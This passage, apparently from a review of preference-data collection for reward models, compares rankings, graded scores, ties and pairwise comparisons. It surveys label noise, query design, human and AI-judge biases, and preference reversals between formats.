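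The bound also applies only to choosing a single best item. Under the Plackett-Luce model, a full ranking of *K* items consists of *K* − 1 such choices, so the same argument does not rule out a saving that grows with *K*. This fits the earlier calculation, in which a ranking of four items conveyed three times as much information as a choice of the best of four.

### Which items to show

More answers may not help if they are about the wrong items. In a four-option example from Zhu and colleagues, a system always chooses the option with the highest estimated score. On average, its choice is worse than the best option at every sample size, because there is too little data on some options. To correct for this, they lower the estimated scores of options with little data.

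A developer can also prevent such gaps before labelling starts. *Optimal Design for Human Preference Elicitation* (Mukherjee, Lalitha and colleagues, 2024) presents a method for choosing which lists of answers to show labellers. The method represents each answer by a set of numerical features and works out how often to show each list so that the labels cover all the ways the answers differ. Suppose only one list in 400 contains any information about a certain feature. Random selection would show that list in one query in 400, on average, while this method would show it more often.

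Mukherjee and colleagues tested their method on 2,000 questions with five answers each from Nectar, a dataset of ranked answers from language models. With 150 rankings, it made as few ordering errors as the closest competing method did with 500. In a similar test with pairs of answers from a dataset by the AI company Anthropic, it needed 300 comparisons where competing methods needed 1,000. Careful selection cut the number of queries by a factor of more than three for both pairs and lists of five. That is close to the gain from a ranking of four over a single comparison in the earlier calculation, and it requires no extra work from the labeller.

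These tests simulated labellers with a Plackett-Luce model fitted to the original data, so the labellers ranked five answers without any loss of care. The method also works with scores, but its theory treats the scores in a list as independent judgements, as *RLHF-Blender* does when it splits scores given on one screen. The error bound for rankings grows with *K*⁶, but this isn't good evidence that longer lists are worse, because the bound builds on the one by Zhu and colleagues and may be just as loose.

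### More possible answers about the same pair

Developers can also get more information from a comparison by allowing finer answers. Suppose 80 per cent of people would prefer the first of two responses. If labellers have to pick one, 80 per cent of the labels will be 1 and 20 per cent will be 0. Liu and colleagues show how a three-level scale can give the same average with less variation. If 60 per cent of the labels are 1 and 40 per cent are ties, coded as 0.5, the average is still 0.8, but the variance falls from 0.16 to 0.06. If the scale also includes "slightly better", coded as 0.75, a mix of 80 per cent "slightly better" and 20 per cent "better", coded as 1, reduces the variance to 0.01. A developer would have to average 16 forced choices to get an estimate with as little variance as one of these finer answers.

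This is a best case, because every label is one of the two levels nearest to the true percentage. In practice, someone who strongly prefers the second response may well answer 0. If everyone uses only the two ends of the scale, the extra levels add no information.

Liu and colleagues prove that finer labels are at least as good as forced choices if both are right on average. They use *Rademacher complexity*, which measures how well a model can fit random noise attached to its training examples. Finer labels lower it or leave it unchanged, and when it is lower, the model is less likely to learn chance patterns in the data. With unlimited data, all scales that are right on average lead to the same result, so a developer with few labels per pair has the most to gain from a finer scale.

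Liu and colleagues tested this by training two small reward models, based on the language models Llama and Gemma, on the same pairs with four kinds of label. The table shows the percentage of pairs that the models ordered correctly, averaged over five training runs. RewardBench is a separate test for reward models, whose pairs differ from those used in training.

| Labels | Llama, similar pairs | Llama, RewardBench | Gemma, similar pairs | Gemma, RewardBench |
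|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forced choice | 93.3 | 76.7 | 93.7 | 82.4 |
| Three levels | 93.6 | 80.2 | 93.8 | 85.8 |
| Five levels | 93.7 | 81.0 | 93.7 | 85.8 |
| Exact probability | 93.8 | 81.9 | 94.0 | 87.0 |

The scale made almost no difference on pairs like those in training. Finer labels helped on RewardBench, but most of the gain came from adding a tie. Going from three levels to five added less than a point for Llama and nothing for Gemma.

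These graded answers came from a larger reward model, not from people. The model supplied a probability for each pair, and the researchers used it to draw labels that were right on average. The experiment therefore shows what finer labels can do when the main assumption holds, but not whether people can provide them.

### What a tie adds

A tie tells the developer that two items are close, which forced choices reveal only after many answers. Liu and colleagues discuss a 1967 extension of the Bradley-Terry model by Rao and Kupper that makes this explicit. It adds a number λ, at least 1, that controls how readily labellers call a tie:

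$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + \lambda e^{r_B}}$$

The formula for the chance of B winning is the same with A and B swapped, and the remaining probability is the chance of a tie. If λ is 1.5, labellers would call a tie between A and B about 19 per cent of the time, but between A and D only about 4 per cent of the time.

Liu and colleagues prefer to code a tie as half a win, because λ needs tuning and a five-level version would add two more parameters to tune. They also argue that a reward model, unlike a football forecaster, doesn't need to predict ties, because it only has to capture which responses people tend to prefer.

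In a second experiment, they kept the number of training pairs at 32,768 and varied the share of ties. On pairs similar to the training data, both models did better with 25, 50 or 75 per cent ties than with none. Gemma's accuracy rose from 93.6 to 95.3 per cent when half the pairs were ties. On RewardBench, Llama did best with 75 per cent ties and Gemma with 25 per cent, but both did slightly worse with 50 per cent than with none.

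When every pair was a tie, training failed, and accuracy on RewardBench fell to 44 per cent for Llama and 49 per cent for Gemma. A model can fit such data perfectly by giving every response the same score. Ties show which scores should be close together, but the developer still needs some decisive answers to show which should be higher.

### Finer answers from a group

*Granular feedback merits sophisticated aggregation* by Kagrecha, Marklund and colleagues (2025) used answers from real people. Thirty-nine crowdworkers in Thailand each answered 1,020 questions about social attitudes, such as how comfortable they felt discussing politics with relatives at holiday gatherings. Their answers, given on an 11-point scale from −5 to 5, are unary feedback.

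Kagrecha and colleagues compared two ways of using answers from some of these people to predict how the answers of 19 others would be distributed. The first, a form of averaging, takes the distribution of answers in the small group and pulls it towards the usual distribution across all questions. The second is a neural network that learns from earlier questions how the group's answers relate to everyone else's. On the 11-point scale, the network needed 54 per cent fewer people to predict as well as averaging did. When the researchers merged the answers into five levels, it needed 44 per cent fewer. With only two levels, it needed about 17 people to match averaging with 18.

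Averaging ignores much of the detail in a fine scale. It estimates how many people would answer 2 or lower by counting how many in the group did so, which treats a 2 the same as a −5. The network can use the exact answers and learn each person's habits. For example, if someone who usually answers −4 gives a −1, other people's answers will probably be more positive than usual. A two-point scale provides little of this extra detail.

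The researchers created the two-point answers by converting the 11-point ones and assigning neutral answers to either side at random. People with neutral answers might have leaned one way if they had been made to choose between two options. The study also compares two ways of combining answers on each scale, so it doesn't directly show how much better a fine scale is than a coarse one.

The finding still matters for AI training, where developers often collect fine-grained answers and then simplify them, as Llama 3's developers did. Kagrecha and colleagues describe four earlier projects, from 2020 to 2023, that also reduced graded preferences to wins, losses and sometimes ties before training the reward model. In a test with a measure closer to this kind of training, the network still needed 29 per cent fewer people than averaging on the five-point scale.

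The network needs extra answers to learn people's habits. Kagrecha and colleagues give an example with 10,000 questions. Averaging with 20 people per question would take 200,000 answers. The network would need 14 people per question, plus 20 more people on 1,000 of the questions for training. That makes 160,000 answers, or 20 per cent fewer. But this assumes that the same people answer every question. In a large labelling project, each person usually sees only part of the data, so many answers would be missing and the network might need more training data.

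## Are comparisons faster and more accurate than scores?

A 1–7 score can carry almost three times as much information as a choice between two items, but only if people make few mistakes with it. Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014), in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, measured how many mistakes people make in each format. They ran seven experiments on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small jobs for pay. Each experiment randomly assigned 100 participants, paid 20 cents each, to give scores or make comparisons.

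Every question had a numerical answer, such as the age of a person in a photograph. Participants in the scoring version entered the number. Those in the comparison version saw the questions in pairs and picked the one with the larger answer. To measure errors the same way in both versions, Shah and colleagues turned the scores into comparisons by checking which of two consecutive answers from the same participant was larger. They counted a tie as half an error.

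| Task | Error, comparing | Error, scoring | Time, comparing | Time, scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of 10 advertising taglines | 29% | 31% | 251 s | 342 s |
| Areas of 25 circles | 6% | 18% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Spelling mistakes in 8 paragraphs | 40% | 46% | 144 s | 525 s |
| Ages of people in 10 photographs | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| Distances between 16 pairs of cities | 17% | 46% | 84 s | 305 s |
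| Frequencies of 10 piano notes | 20% | 31% | 66 s | 134 s |
| Relevance of 20 image search results | 22% | 27% | 105 s | 185 s |

The times are medians for the whole task. Taglines and search results have no right answers, so their "error" is the share of answers that disagreed with each other. Some of that disagreement may be differences in taste.

People made fewer errors when comparing items than when scoring them in all seven tasks, but the difference ranged from 29 percentage points for distances to two for taglines. A two-point difference between groups of about 50 people could easily be due to chance.

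Each derived comparison used two scores from the same participant, so it made no difference whether that participant was lenient or strict. The extra errors must therefore have arisen within each person's own scores, not from differences in how participants used the scale.

### Why scores don't already contain the comparisons

Scores can seem at least as informative as comparisons, because a developer who has scores for two items can work out which is higher and by how much. A theorem in information theory, the *data processing inequality*, appears to support this argument. It states that processing data cannot add information about whatever the data describe.

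The theorem is correct, but it covers only comparisons derived from recorded scores. A person who looks at two items together makes a new observation. If people compared items by silently scoring each one and picking the higher score, their direct comparisons would contain the same mistakes as the derived ones. In the experiments, the direct comparisons contained fewer mistakes, which suggests that people compare in some other way. For example, few people can put a number on the frequency of a piano note, but many can hear which of two notes is higher.

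A direct comparison can convey much more information than one derived from two scores. If we treat all pairs alike, the formula in the previous section gives about 0.34 bits for a direct comparison of two distances and less than 0.01 bits for one derived from scores.

### Time per task and time per answer

Scoring took between 1.4 and 3.6 times as long as comparing. However, these times are for whole tasks, and Shah and colleagues don't give the number of comparisons in each. If every item appeared in only one pair, participants who compared gave half as many answers as those who scored.

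In that case, a single comparison was quicker than a single score only in the tasks where comparing took less than half as long in total as scoring. These were spelling, distances, ages and, narrowly, piano notes. For ages, five comparisons in 31 seconds would be 6.2 seconds each, against 7 seconds for each of ten scores. For taglines, circles and search results, a comparison would have taken longer than a score.

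Participants seem to have made more than five comparisons in some tasks. For spelling, distances and piano notes, the researchers later estimated a quality for every item with a method that works only if a chain of comparisons links all the items. Linking the eight paragraphs in the spelling task requires at least seven different pairs. If all participants saw the same pairs, a spelling comparison took at most 21 seconds, against 66 for a score. The researchers left the age task out of these estimates because its comparisons did not link all the photographs, so participants may well have made only five comparisons in that task.

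Comparisons can also be faster because people take less care. A participant has to read every word to count spelling mistakes, but can pick the worse of two paragraphs after a glance at each. Participants who compared paragraphs were wrong 40 per cent of the time, not much better than guessing.

### When lower noise is enough

Even an accurate comparison conveys at most one bit, so fewer errors per answer don't guarantee better results overall. To weigh noise against information, Shah and colleagues assume each item has a true quality *w*. A score is this quality plus random noise with standard deviation σ_c. Comparisons follow the Thurstone model, an older relative of the Bradley-Terry model. In the Thurstone model, people perceive the difference between two items' qualities plus random noise with standard deviation σ_o, and pick whichever item seems better.

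The developer has *n* labels to spend on *d* items and spreads them evenly. With scores, each item gets *n*/*d* of them, and averaging them divides the noise variance by that number. The expected squared error per item is therefore

$$E_{\text{scores}} = \frac{d\,\sigma_c^2}{n}$$

With ten items, 1,000 scores and a noise of 1, each item gets 100 scores and the error is 0.01. For comparisons there is no such simple formula, but the theorem puts the error of the best possible method, in the worst case, between two limits:

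$$0.0008\,\kappa\,\frac{d\,\sigma_o^2}{n} \;\le\; E_{\text{comparisons}} \;\le\; \frac{5}{\kappa^2}\,\frac{d\,\sigma_o^2}{n}$$

Here κ is *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the chance that the best item allowed by the model beats the worst. If the best item nearly always wins, κ is close to zero and the upper limit is very high. Labellers then give the same answer almost every time, so the developer can't tell whether the gap between the items is large or enormous.

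All these expressions are proportional to *d*/*n*, the number of items divided by the number of labels, so doubling the labels halves the error from scores and both limits for comparisons. Collecting more labels therefore gives neither format a lasting advantage, and the choice depends on how noisy comparisons are relative to scores.

The theorem doesn't give the exact noise level at which one method becomes better than the other. κ is never more than a quarter, and even then the coefficient of *d*σ_o²/*n* could be anything from 0.0002 to 80. Comparisons are certain to do better only if their noise is less than about a ninth of the noise in scores, and scores are certain to do better only if comparisons are about 70 times noisier. Most real tasks probably fall in between. The theorem also assumes that the developer knows σ_o and the range of qualities, and it accounts for the number of labels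 but not the time they take.

### Trying both formats first

Shah and colleagues recommend a pilot in which the developer collects a few labels in each format on items with known answers, estimates the noise in both, and then chooses a format. Because the theorem leaves such a wide gap, it is safer to go on to compute final estimates from each format's labels and see which are closer to the known answers.

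The researchers ran this kind of check on three of their own tasks. They drew five participants at random from each version, estimated the items' qualities from the pooled answers, and repeated this 100 times. The table shows the average squared error and the average Kendall's tau, which is 1 if the estimated order matches the true order, 0 if the two are unrelated and −1 if they are reversed.

| Task | Squared error, comparing | Squared error, scoring | Tau, comparing | Tau, scoring |
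|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling | 0.358 | 0.350 | 0.277 | 0.129 |
| Distances | 0.168 | 0.330 | 0.547 | 0.085 |
| Piano notes | 0.444 | 0.508 | 0.513 | 0.304 |

Comparisons gave a better order in all three tasks. They also halved the squared error for distances, but the differences for spelling and piano notes are small compared with the variation between draws.

The paper counts spelling as a narrow win for scores, because the two formats had similar error rates and scores carry more information. But at the median times, five participants would need a total of 44 minutes for scores and only 12 for comparisons. In those 44 minutes of participants' time, the developer could have collected comparisons from 18 people.

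However, before measuring the errors, the researchers rescaled the true values and both sets of estimates to run from −1 to 1. This removed the zero point and the unit, which comparisons can't provide. A developer who wants to know how many spelling mistakes a paragraph contains, not just which paragraph has the most, would still need scores.

For summaries, a pilot also needs items with known answers. A developer could create some by planting errors, such as a wrong date in summary A, so that the original should always win. But a format that works well for planted errors may not work as well for judging clarity or tone.

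### Which pairs to compare

If the pilot favours comparisons, the developer still has to choose which pairs to compare. Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015), in *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons*, worked out how this choice affects the error. With *n* comparisons of *d* items, the total squared error is proportional to *d*²/*n* for the best sets of pairs and at least proportional to *d*³/*n* for the poor ones. For 100 items, a poor set could produce about 100 times as much error as one of the best from the same number of labels, though the constants differ between sets.

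A chain, in which labellers compare each item only with its neighbours, is a poor design. To place the first item relative to the hundredth, the developer has to add up 99 estimated gaps, and the errors add up too. Joining the ends into a ring doesn't solve this. In another poor design, labellers compare every pair within each of two groups, but only one pair across the groups. Hardly any labels go to that pair, yet everything the developer knows about how the groups compare depends on it.

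Comparing every pair works well, but 100 items make 4,950 pairs. When there are fewer labels, the paper recommends choosing pairs that form an *expander*, a sparse network in which each item has only a few partners but every large group is still well connected to the rest. Drawing several partners at random for each item usually produces one. With four partners per item, 100 items would take 200 pairs.

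Comparing every item with one fixed reference item is also among the best designs, up to a constant factor, and it gives labellers a consistent standard. But if the reference is far better or worse than most items, the answers are too predictable to be very useful.

These results assume that the developer estimates each item's quality separately and that comparisons link all the items. In language-model training, labellers usually compare outputs for the same prompt, so the advice on pairs applies to each prompt separately.

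### Captions and paintings

Two small 2026 studies from the Rochester Institute of Technology timed individual answers. In the first, *Modeling Art Evaluations from Comparative Judgments* (Bethi, Jhade and colleagues, 2026), seven people scored ten paintings for beauty and liking, then made ten comparisons. The researchers excluded two people who gave nearly constant answers. The other five took an average of 27.28 seconds per score and 10.71 seconds per comparison.

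Everyone scored before comparing, so practice may partly explain why comparing was faster. Comparing also didn't make people agree more. In the paper's tables, two participants agreed on an average of 72 per cent of the choices derived from their scores, but only 52 per cent of direct comparisons, which is about what chance would produce. These averages cover both kinds of painting and both questions. The researchers left out pairs with equal scores, which removed many of the closest choices from the scoring results, and each participant made only five comparisons for each kind of painting. The figures are too uncertain to show that scoring is more reliable, but they don't show that comparing is more reliable either.

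In *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (Minni, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), eight people judged how well captions described images. They scored ten captions from 1 to 5 and compared twenty pairs of captions, ten for different images and ten for the same image.

| Task | Seconds per answer | Agreement between two raters |
|---|---|---|
| Score, converted to choices | 10.16 | 85% |
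| Comparison, different images | 9.45 | 95% |
| Comparison, same image | 9.52 | 90% |

Minni and colleagues describe comparisons as faster in their abstract, but acknowledge in the discussion that the time advantage isn't significant. When both captions described the same image, four of the eight participants were quicker at comparing and four at scoring. The researchers attribute this to reading, which took up much of the ten seconds and roughly doubles with two captions.

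The 95 per cent agreement is high largely because many pairs were easy. In ratings from an earlier dataset, paired captions for different images differed by an average of 2.57 points on the five-point scale. Those for the same image differed by only 1.16 points, which makes them a fairer test. The ten captions that participants scored differed by about 1.4 points on average, so the choices derived from scores should have been slightly easier than the same-image pairs, yet people agreed on them less. This favours comparing, though there were only ten pairs and eight people.

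The painting experts in the study by Zhao and colleagues also agreed more when comparing paintings than when scoring them, but they were no faster. Based on their total hours, they averaged roughly 40 seconds per pair compared and 35 seconds per painting scored.

Faster comparisons save money only if the developer doesn't need many more of them than scores. Bethi and colleagues estimate that collecting five scores for each of 1,000 paintings would take 38 hours. Five comparisons per painting would take 15 hours, and ten would take 30. The number needed depends on the purpose. In *Comparative Separation*, Xi, Capak and colleagues (2026) studied how to check whether a yes-or-no classifier makes equally many errors for different groups. They calculated that this check needs twice as many comparisons as single labels to reach the same statistical power. Comparing therefore saves time on this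 check only if each comparison takes less than half as long as a label.

### Are ratings numbers at all?

Yannakakis and Martínez (2015) object to scores on principle. In *Ratings are overrated!*, they argue that the levels of a rating scale are only ordered labels. The step from "fairly" to "extremely" may be larger than the step from "moderately" to "fairly", and it may differ between people. In their view, averaging ratings therefore treats an order as if it were a measurement. They recommend asking people to rank items instead. Where only ratings exist, they recommend converting each person's ratings into an order and never comparing ratings across people.

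Yannakakis and Martínez's paper is a short review with no new experiment, and several of the studies it relies on are their own. In one, by Yannakakis and Hallam (2011), the same people gave both ratings and ranks, and the ratings were less consistent and depended more on the order of the items. Yannakakis and Martínez also discuss a 2010 paper by Norman, who found in one dataset that a standard correlation, which treats ratings as numbers, gave much the same result as one based on ranks. They reply that this may justify the usual statistics but doesn't remove the biases in the ratings.

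The objection has less force when the answer is a number, such as a person's age or a count of spelling mistakes. These come in equal units, so it makes sense to average people's estimates. The quality of a summary has no such unit, so converting scores into an order is a sensible precaution, but it doesn't fully replace asking people to compare. Shah and colleagues converted each person's scores into an order, much as the review recommends, and still found more errors than in direct comparisons.

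Scores can also do poorly because of the interface used to collect them. *Baby Bear* (2024) tested several scoring interfaces for rating the sentiment of written reviews. Ratings were most consistent with a single slider or a single row of levels, and the slider was the quickest overall. A developer who pilots comparisons against scores should therefore use a good interface for each.

### Tasks that favour comparing

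Comparing seems to improve accuracy most where people can perceive a difference but have no reliable number for it. It cut errors by about two-thirds for the areas of circles and the distances between cities, and by a third for piano notes. The improvement was only four points for ages, which everyone has practice judging in years. Taglines are an exception, because they have no natural unit either but comparing hardly helped. People may still disagree about taste however they give their answers.

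Comparing saves the most time when scoring takes work that choosing doesn't, such as counting mistakes. It saves little when most of the time goes on reading. Suppose a labeller reads 240 words a minute, and a 20-word question has two answers of 480 words each. The labeller reads for just over two minutes before scoring one answer and just over four before comparing both, so a quicker decision makes little difference. For two 60-word summaries of a 600-word article, the labeller reads for two minutes and 45 seconds before scoring one summary, and only 15 seconds longer before comparing both.

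## Why do scores and comparisons of the same items disagree?

When labellers both score and compare the same summaries, the summary with the highest score is often not the one that wins the comparisons. If they were estimating ages or distances, a developer could check both formats against the right answer. Nobody has a right answer for the quality of a summary, so it is harder to tell whether one format is less accurate or whether labellers judge different things in each.

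### The same answers, scored and compared

In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) measured how often scores and comparisons disagree. They had Alpaca-7B, an early open language model, write five responses to each of about 5,200 instructions. GPT-3.5, then the model behind ChatGPT, scored each response on its own from 1 to 7 and also chose the better response in each pair. For a sample of 500 pairs, 13 people on Mechanical Turk scored the responses and 13 others compared them, with four people judging each response or pair.

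The researchers then turned the scores into choices. The response with the higher score won, and equal scores made a tie. Each format could therefore produce a win for either response or a tie, and any difference between the two results counted as a disagreement. The formats disagreed on 59.4 per cent of pairs when people judged them, with the researchers combining their answers in threes, and on 58 per cent when GPT-3.5 did.

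The rule counts tied scores as a disagreement if the labeller picks one item when forced to choose. In the swimming pool example, the labeller gave summaries A and B a 6 each but picked A, having thought it slightly better all along. Bansal and colleagues' results let us separate such cases from real reversals.

| Result for a pair | People | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Same result in both formats | 40.6% | 42.0% |
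| Tie in one format, winner in the other | 45.0% | 49.1% |
| Opposite winners | 14.2% | 8.9% |

Ties account for about three-quarters of the human disagreements and for more than four-fifths of GPT-3.5's. Some of these ties come from how the researchers collected the answers. About 80 per cent of responses scored above 4, which left only three levels to tell most of them apart, but on the comparison screen the researchers asked people to use the "equal" button sparingly. GPT-3.5 had no such button. The researchers asked it about every pair in both orders and recorded a tie if its answer changed, which happened for 47 per cent of pairs.

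Ties explain only part of the disagreement. Among pairs with a winner in both formats, the two winners differed 34 per cent of the time for people and 38 per cent for GPT-3.5. Choosing at random would give 50 per cent.

### How much of this is noise?

Two labellers who use the same format also disagree, especially about close items. By the Bradley-Terry formula, a labeller has a 60 per cent chance of preferring A to B, so two labellers who follow the formula will pick different winners 48 per cent of the time. For B and C, which are further apart, they will disagree 37.5 per cent of the time.

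Bansal and colleagues also measured how often people agreed with each other when comparing items. They checked one person's choice against the majority of three others, gave half credit if only one side was a tie, and found 62.7 per cent agreement. Applying the same rule to the table above gives 63.1 per cent agreement between human scores and human comparisons, so by this measure, changing the format reduced agreement no more than changing the labeller did.

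The two figures aren't perfectly comparable, because the 63.1 per cent compares answers combined from three people on each side, which should remove some noise, while the 62.7 per cent uses one person's answer on one side. The format may therefore have had some effect, but the headline figure of about 60 per cent greatly overstates it. The labels were also noisy. Unrelated scores and comparisons with the same shares of ties and wins would still have matched for 33 per cent of pairs, and the researchers found a match for 41 per cent.

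The disagreements also followed the pattern expected from noise. The two responses' scores differed by 1.58 points on average when they favoured the same response as the comparison, and by 1.28 points when they favoured the other one. The people who compared responses also disagreed with one another more on the pairs where the two formats disagreed.

Using expert labellers doesn't remove this kind of noise. *Whose Gold?* (2026) finds that in MultiPref, a dataset in which two screened experts compared the same pairs of answers, the experts disagreed 50.1 per cent of the time. They answered on a five-point scale, so some of these disagreements may only be about how much better one answer was.

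### Testing for a difference

A statistical test can show whether direct comparisons and comparisons derived from scores behave like data from a single source. *Two-Sample Testing on Ranked Preference Data and the Role of Modeling Assumptions* (Rastogi, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2020) develops such a test and applies it to six of the seven Mechanical Turk experiments by Shah and colleagues. The data included 2,017 direct comparisons and 1,671 comparisons derived from scores, covering 74 items.

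For every pair of items, the test compares how often each item won in the two sets of data, then adds up the differences. The researchers pooled all the comparisons, split them at random into two sets of the original sizes, and recalculated the total, repeating this many times. If the source made no difference, the real split should produce a total similar to those from the random splits. Only about 0.3 per cent of random splits produced a difference as large as the real one. The test doesn't rely on the Bradley-Terry model or any similar formula, and it doesn't always find a difference. When Rastogi and colleagues compared the results of European football teams in two consecutive seasons, 97 per cent of random splits produced a difference at least as large as the real one.

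The result for people's judgements is probably sound, although the test treats all comparisons as independent and each participant supplied several. But it doesn't show why the two sets differ. Suppose people choose B over C 75 per cent of the time when they compare them directly, but B gets the higher score only 60 per cent of the time because scores are noisier. With enough data the test will detect the difference, even though B wins more often in both formats. Shah and colleagues had already found more errors in the converted scores from these experiments, so extra noise alone could explain the result.

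### Qualities that only a comparison reveals

The favourite can change if labellers pay attention to different qualities in each format. Hsee (1996), in *The Evaluability Hypothesis*, showed this with consumer goods. He asked 202 students what they would pay for a CD changer, a machine that holds several music discs. One model held 5 CDs and had a distortion rating of 0.003 per cent, and the other held 20 CDs and had a rating of 0.01 per cent. All students learned that lower distortion means better sound. Some saw and priced both models, and others only one. Half the students also learned that ratings on the market ran from 0.002 to 0.012 per cent. *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options* (Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues, 1999) gives the average prices.

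| What students saw | 5 CDs, better sound | 20 CDs, worse sound |
|---|---|---|
| Both models | $228 | $204 |
| One model | $212 | $256 |
| Both models, with the range of ratings | $222 | $186 |
| One model, with the range of ratings | $222 | $177 |

Students who saw only one model could tell that 20 CDs was a lot, but few knew whether 0.01 per cent distortion was good or bad, so they priced the machines mainly by capacity. Students who saw both models could tell that one had about a third of the other's distortion, and sound quality counted for more. Once students knew the range of distortion ratings, they could judge the sound of a single machine, and the reversal disappeared.

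All students answered in dollars, so only the number of items judged at once changed, not the response scale. Noise is also a poor explanation, because it would make prices less precise but wouldn't reverse which model students priced higher on average. In another of Hsee's experiments, students offered a programmer with high grades $5,900 a year more than one with more experience when each student saw only one candidate, but $2,000 less when they saw both.

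*How does preference reversal appear and disappear?* also separates the effect of how many items people judge at once from the effect of the response scale. People favoured high-variance gambles when they saw the gambles separately and low-variance ones when they saw them together, whether they were choosing a gamble to play or naming a selling price.

The same thing could happen with summaries. Summary B leaves out the date of the council's vote. A labeller who sees B alone may not notice the omission, but probably will when B is next to A, which gives the date. Clumsy writing is easy to spot in a single summary, so a comparison should do less to change how much it affects the labeller's judgement. If this is right, a rubric that lists the date as a requirement could bring scores and comparisons closer together, as the range of ratings did for the CD changers.

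The students in these experiments knew less about what the items they judged are usually like than a working labeller would. For example, someone who has graded a hundred summaries of council meetings knows that most of them give a date.

### What people said about their choices

Bansal and colleagues believe that a shift in attention explains some of the disagreements they found between scores and comparisons. They asked new groups of labellers to explain their answers for 50 pairs of responses. In one pair, the instruction asked for a short fill-in-the-blank question about peeling, with two people each named once. Neither response followed it properly. Two of the three people who compared the responses preferred the second, and one of them found the first "kind of boring in comparison". The people who scored the responses gave the first a 4 and the second a 2, and listed the rules the second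 broke, such as the word limit.

This fits the idea that comparing draws attention to how two responses differ, while scoring draws it to the instructions. But it is a single case, and the paper's own abstract describes nearly the opposite pattern, in which people gave denser responses higher scores and favoured accuracy in comparisons.

The researchers also tried a third format, in which the labeller saw two responses together and scored each from 1 to 7. These scores disagreed with the scores given to responses shown alone on 58 per cent of 500 pairs. Like Hsee, they changed the number of items judged at once and kept the response scale. However, they didn't ask anyone to score the single responses a second time, so we can't tell how much of the 58 per cent comes from seeing the responses together and how much would appear between any two rounds of scoring.

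### AI judges and confident wording

There is more direct evidence on what changes between formats for AI judges, the language models that developers increasingly use in place of human labellers. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) tested four open models from the Llama and Qwen families as judges. For each pair of answers, they recorded which one the judge preferred, then had another model rewrite the losing answer in a more assertive, wordier or more flattering style without changing its facts. The judge then evaluated the pair again. It switched to the rewritten answer in about 35 per cent of cases when it compared the answers, but in only 9 per cent when it scored them separately.

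In a second test, the judges had to assess only how well answers followed their formatting instructions. All the answers followed them perfectly, so every pair should have tied. The judges gave equal scores to 85 to 93 per cent of pairs, depending on the judge, but when comparing answers they called a tie only 2 to 7 per cent of the time, although the prompt offered that option.

Scoring could seem to resist irrelevant features only because a judge that gives most answers the same score rarely switches its preference, whether a change matters or not. To test this, Tripathi and colleagues paired answers that followed all the instructions with answers that broke one, two or three of them. Both formats usually identified the better answer, so scoring was sensitive enough to detect the violations. When the researchers made the worse answer more assertive, comparisons became much less accurate,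 especially if it broke only one or two instructions, while scores stayed about as accurate.

It isn't clear that people behave the same way. Tripathi and colleagues cite earlier work in which assertive wording also influenced human judgements, but that work didn't compare the two formats. Bansal and colleagues' data offer only partial evidence. Their human labellers called fewer ties in comparisons (31 per cent) than in scores (41 per cent), but the gap was much smaller than for AI judges. Length didn't sway people in either format, as preferred and rejected responses both averaged 49.5 words. Neither finding shows how people respond to confident or flattering wording. To test that, human labellers would need to judge the same kind of rewritten answers in both formats.

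### Each format favours its own reward model

Random errors should largely cancel out over many items. In *Whose Gold?*, for example, crowdworkers and experts often disagreed about individual pairs but ranked the six language models in the same order. A difference between formats that remains after averaging is therefore better evidence that the formats measure different things than a disagreement about individual items.

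Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on GPT-3.5's scores and another on its comparisons. Alpaca wrote 64 responses to each of 553 new instructions, and each reward model selected the one it rated highest. People then compared the selected responses with those from DaVinci-003, an older OpenAI model, with ties counted as half a win.

When people compared the responses, those picked by the comparison-trained model won 45.1 per cent of the time, those picked by the score-trained model won 39.2 per cent, and a response chosen at random from Alpaca's 64 won 33.9 per cent. When people scored the responses instead, the comparison-trained model no longer led. It improved on a random response by 4.3 percentage points, and the score-trained model improved on one by 5.

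When people were the judges, the comparison-trained model was clearly ahead in comparisons and about level in scores. This isn't strong evidence of a reversal, because more frequent ties in the scores would shrink any lead. The reversal is clearer with GPT-3.5 as the judge and a smaller type of reward model. There, the comparison-trained model led by 47.3 per cent to 43.9 per cent in comparisons, but the score-trained model led by 47.7 per cent to 42.0 per cent in scores.

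The two reward models were trained with different formulas, which could have caused the reversal. The researchers therefore converted the scores into choices and trained both models with the same formula, but the pattern remained. This suggests that GPT-3.5's scores and comparisons differ in some systematic way that a reward model can learn. But GPT-3.5 supplied both the training labels and the final judgments, so each reward model may have learned GPT-3.5's quirks in one format and then done better when GPT-3.5 judged in that same format.

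### Is there a true preference to find?

A developer can treat scores and comparisons as two noisy measurements of the same hidden quality. *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators* (2026) assumes that each item has a single value, which generates both thumbs-up ratings and comparisons. The developer can then combine both kinds of label, and the choice of format becomes a question of accuracy. Comparisons did better on most of Shah and colleagues' tasks.

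The experiments on CD changers and the tests of AI judges fit better with the view that scores and comparisons measure different things. Labellers may still have one set of values, but they apply it to whatever they notice, which differs depending on whether they see one item or two.

Placing two items together makes their differences easier to see, whether or not those differences matter. Hsee (1998) asked people to value one or both of two sets of dinnerware. The smaller set had 24 intact pieces, and the larger had the same 24, seven more intact pieces and a few broken ones. People who saw only the smaller set valued it more highly than people who saw only the larger one did. People who saw both valued the larger one more, and they were surely right, since a buyer could throw away the broken pieces and still have more. But comparison made the judgments of Tripathi and colleagues' AI judges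 worse, because it made obvious a difference they should have ignored.

Sunstein (2018), in *On Preferring A to B, While Also Preferring B to A*, notes that reversals like these leave open whether either way of judging is reliable. A developer might favour single scores because a user normally reads one summary on its own. But a resident who reads summary B still misses when the council voted, even if they don't notice the omission.

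The painting experts in Zhao and colleagues' study agreed more when they compared paintings than when they scored them, which suggests that comparisons are less noisy. But labellers can also agree because the same irrelevant feature influences them all, so greater agreement doesn't establish that comparisons are more accurate.

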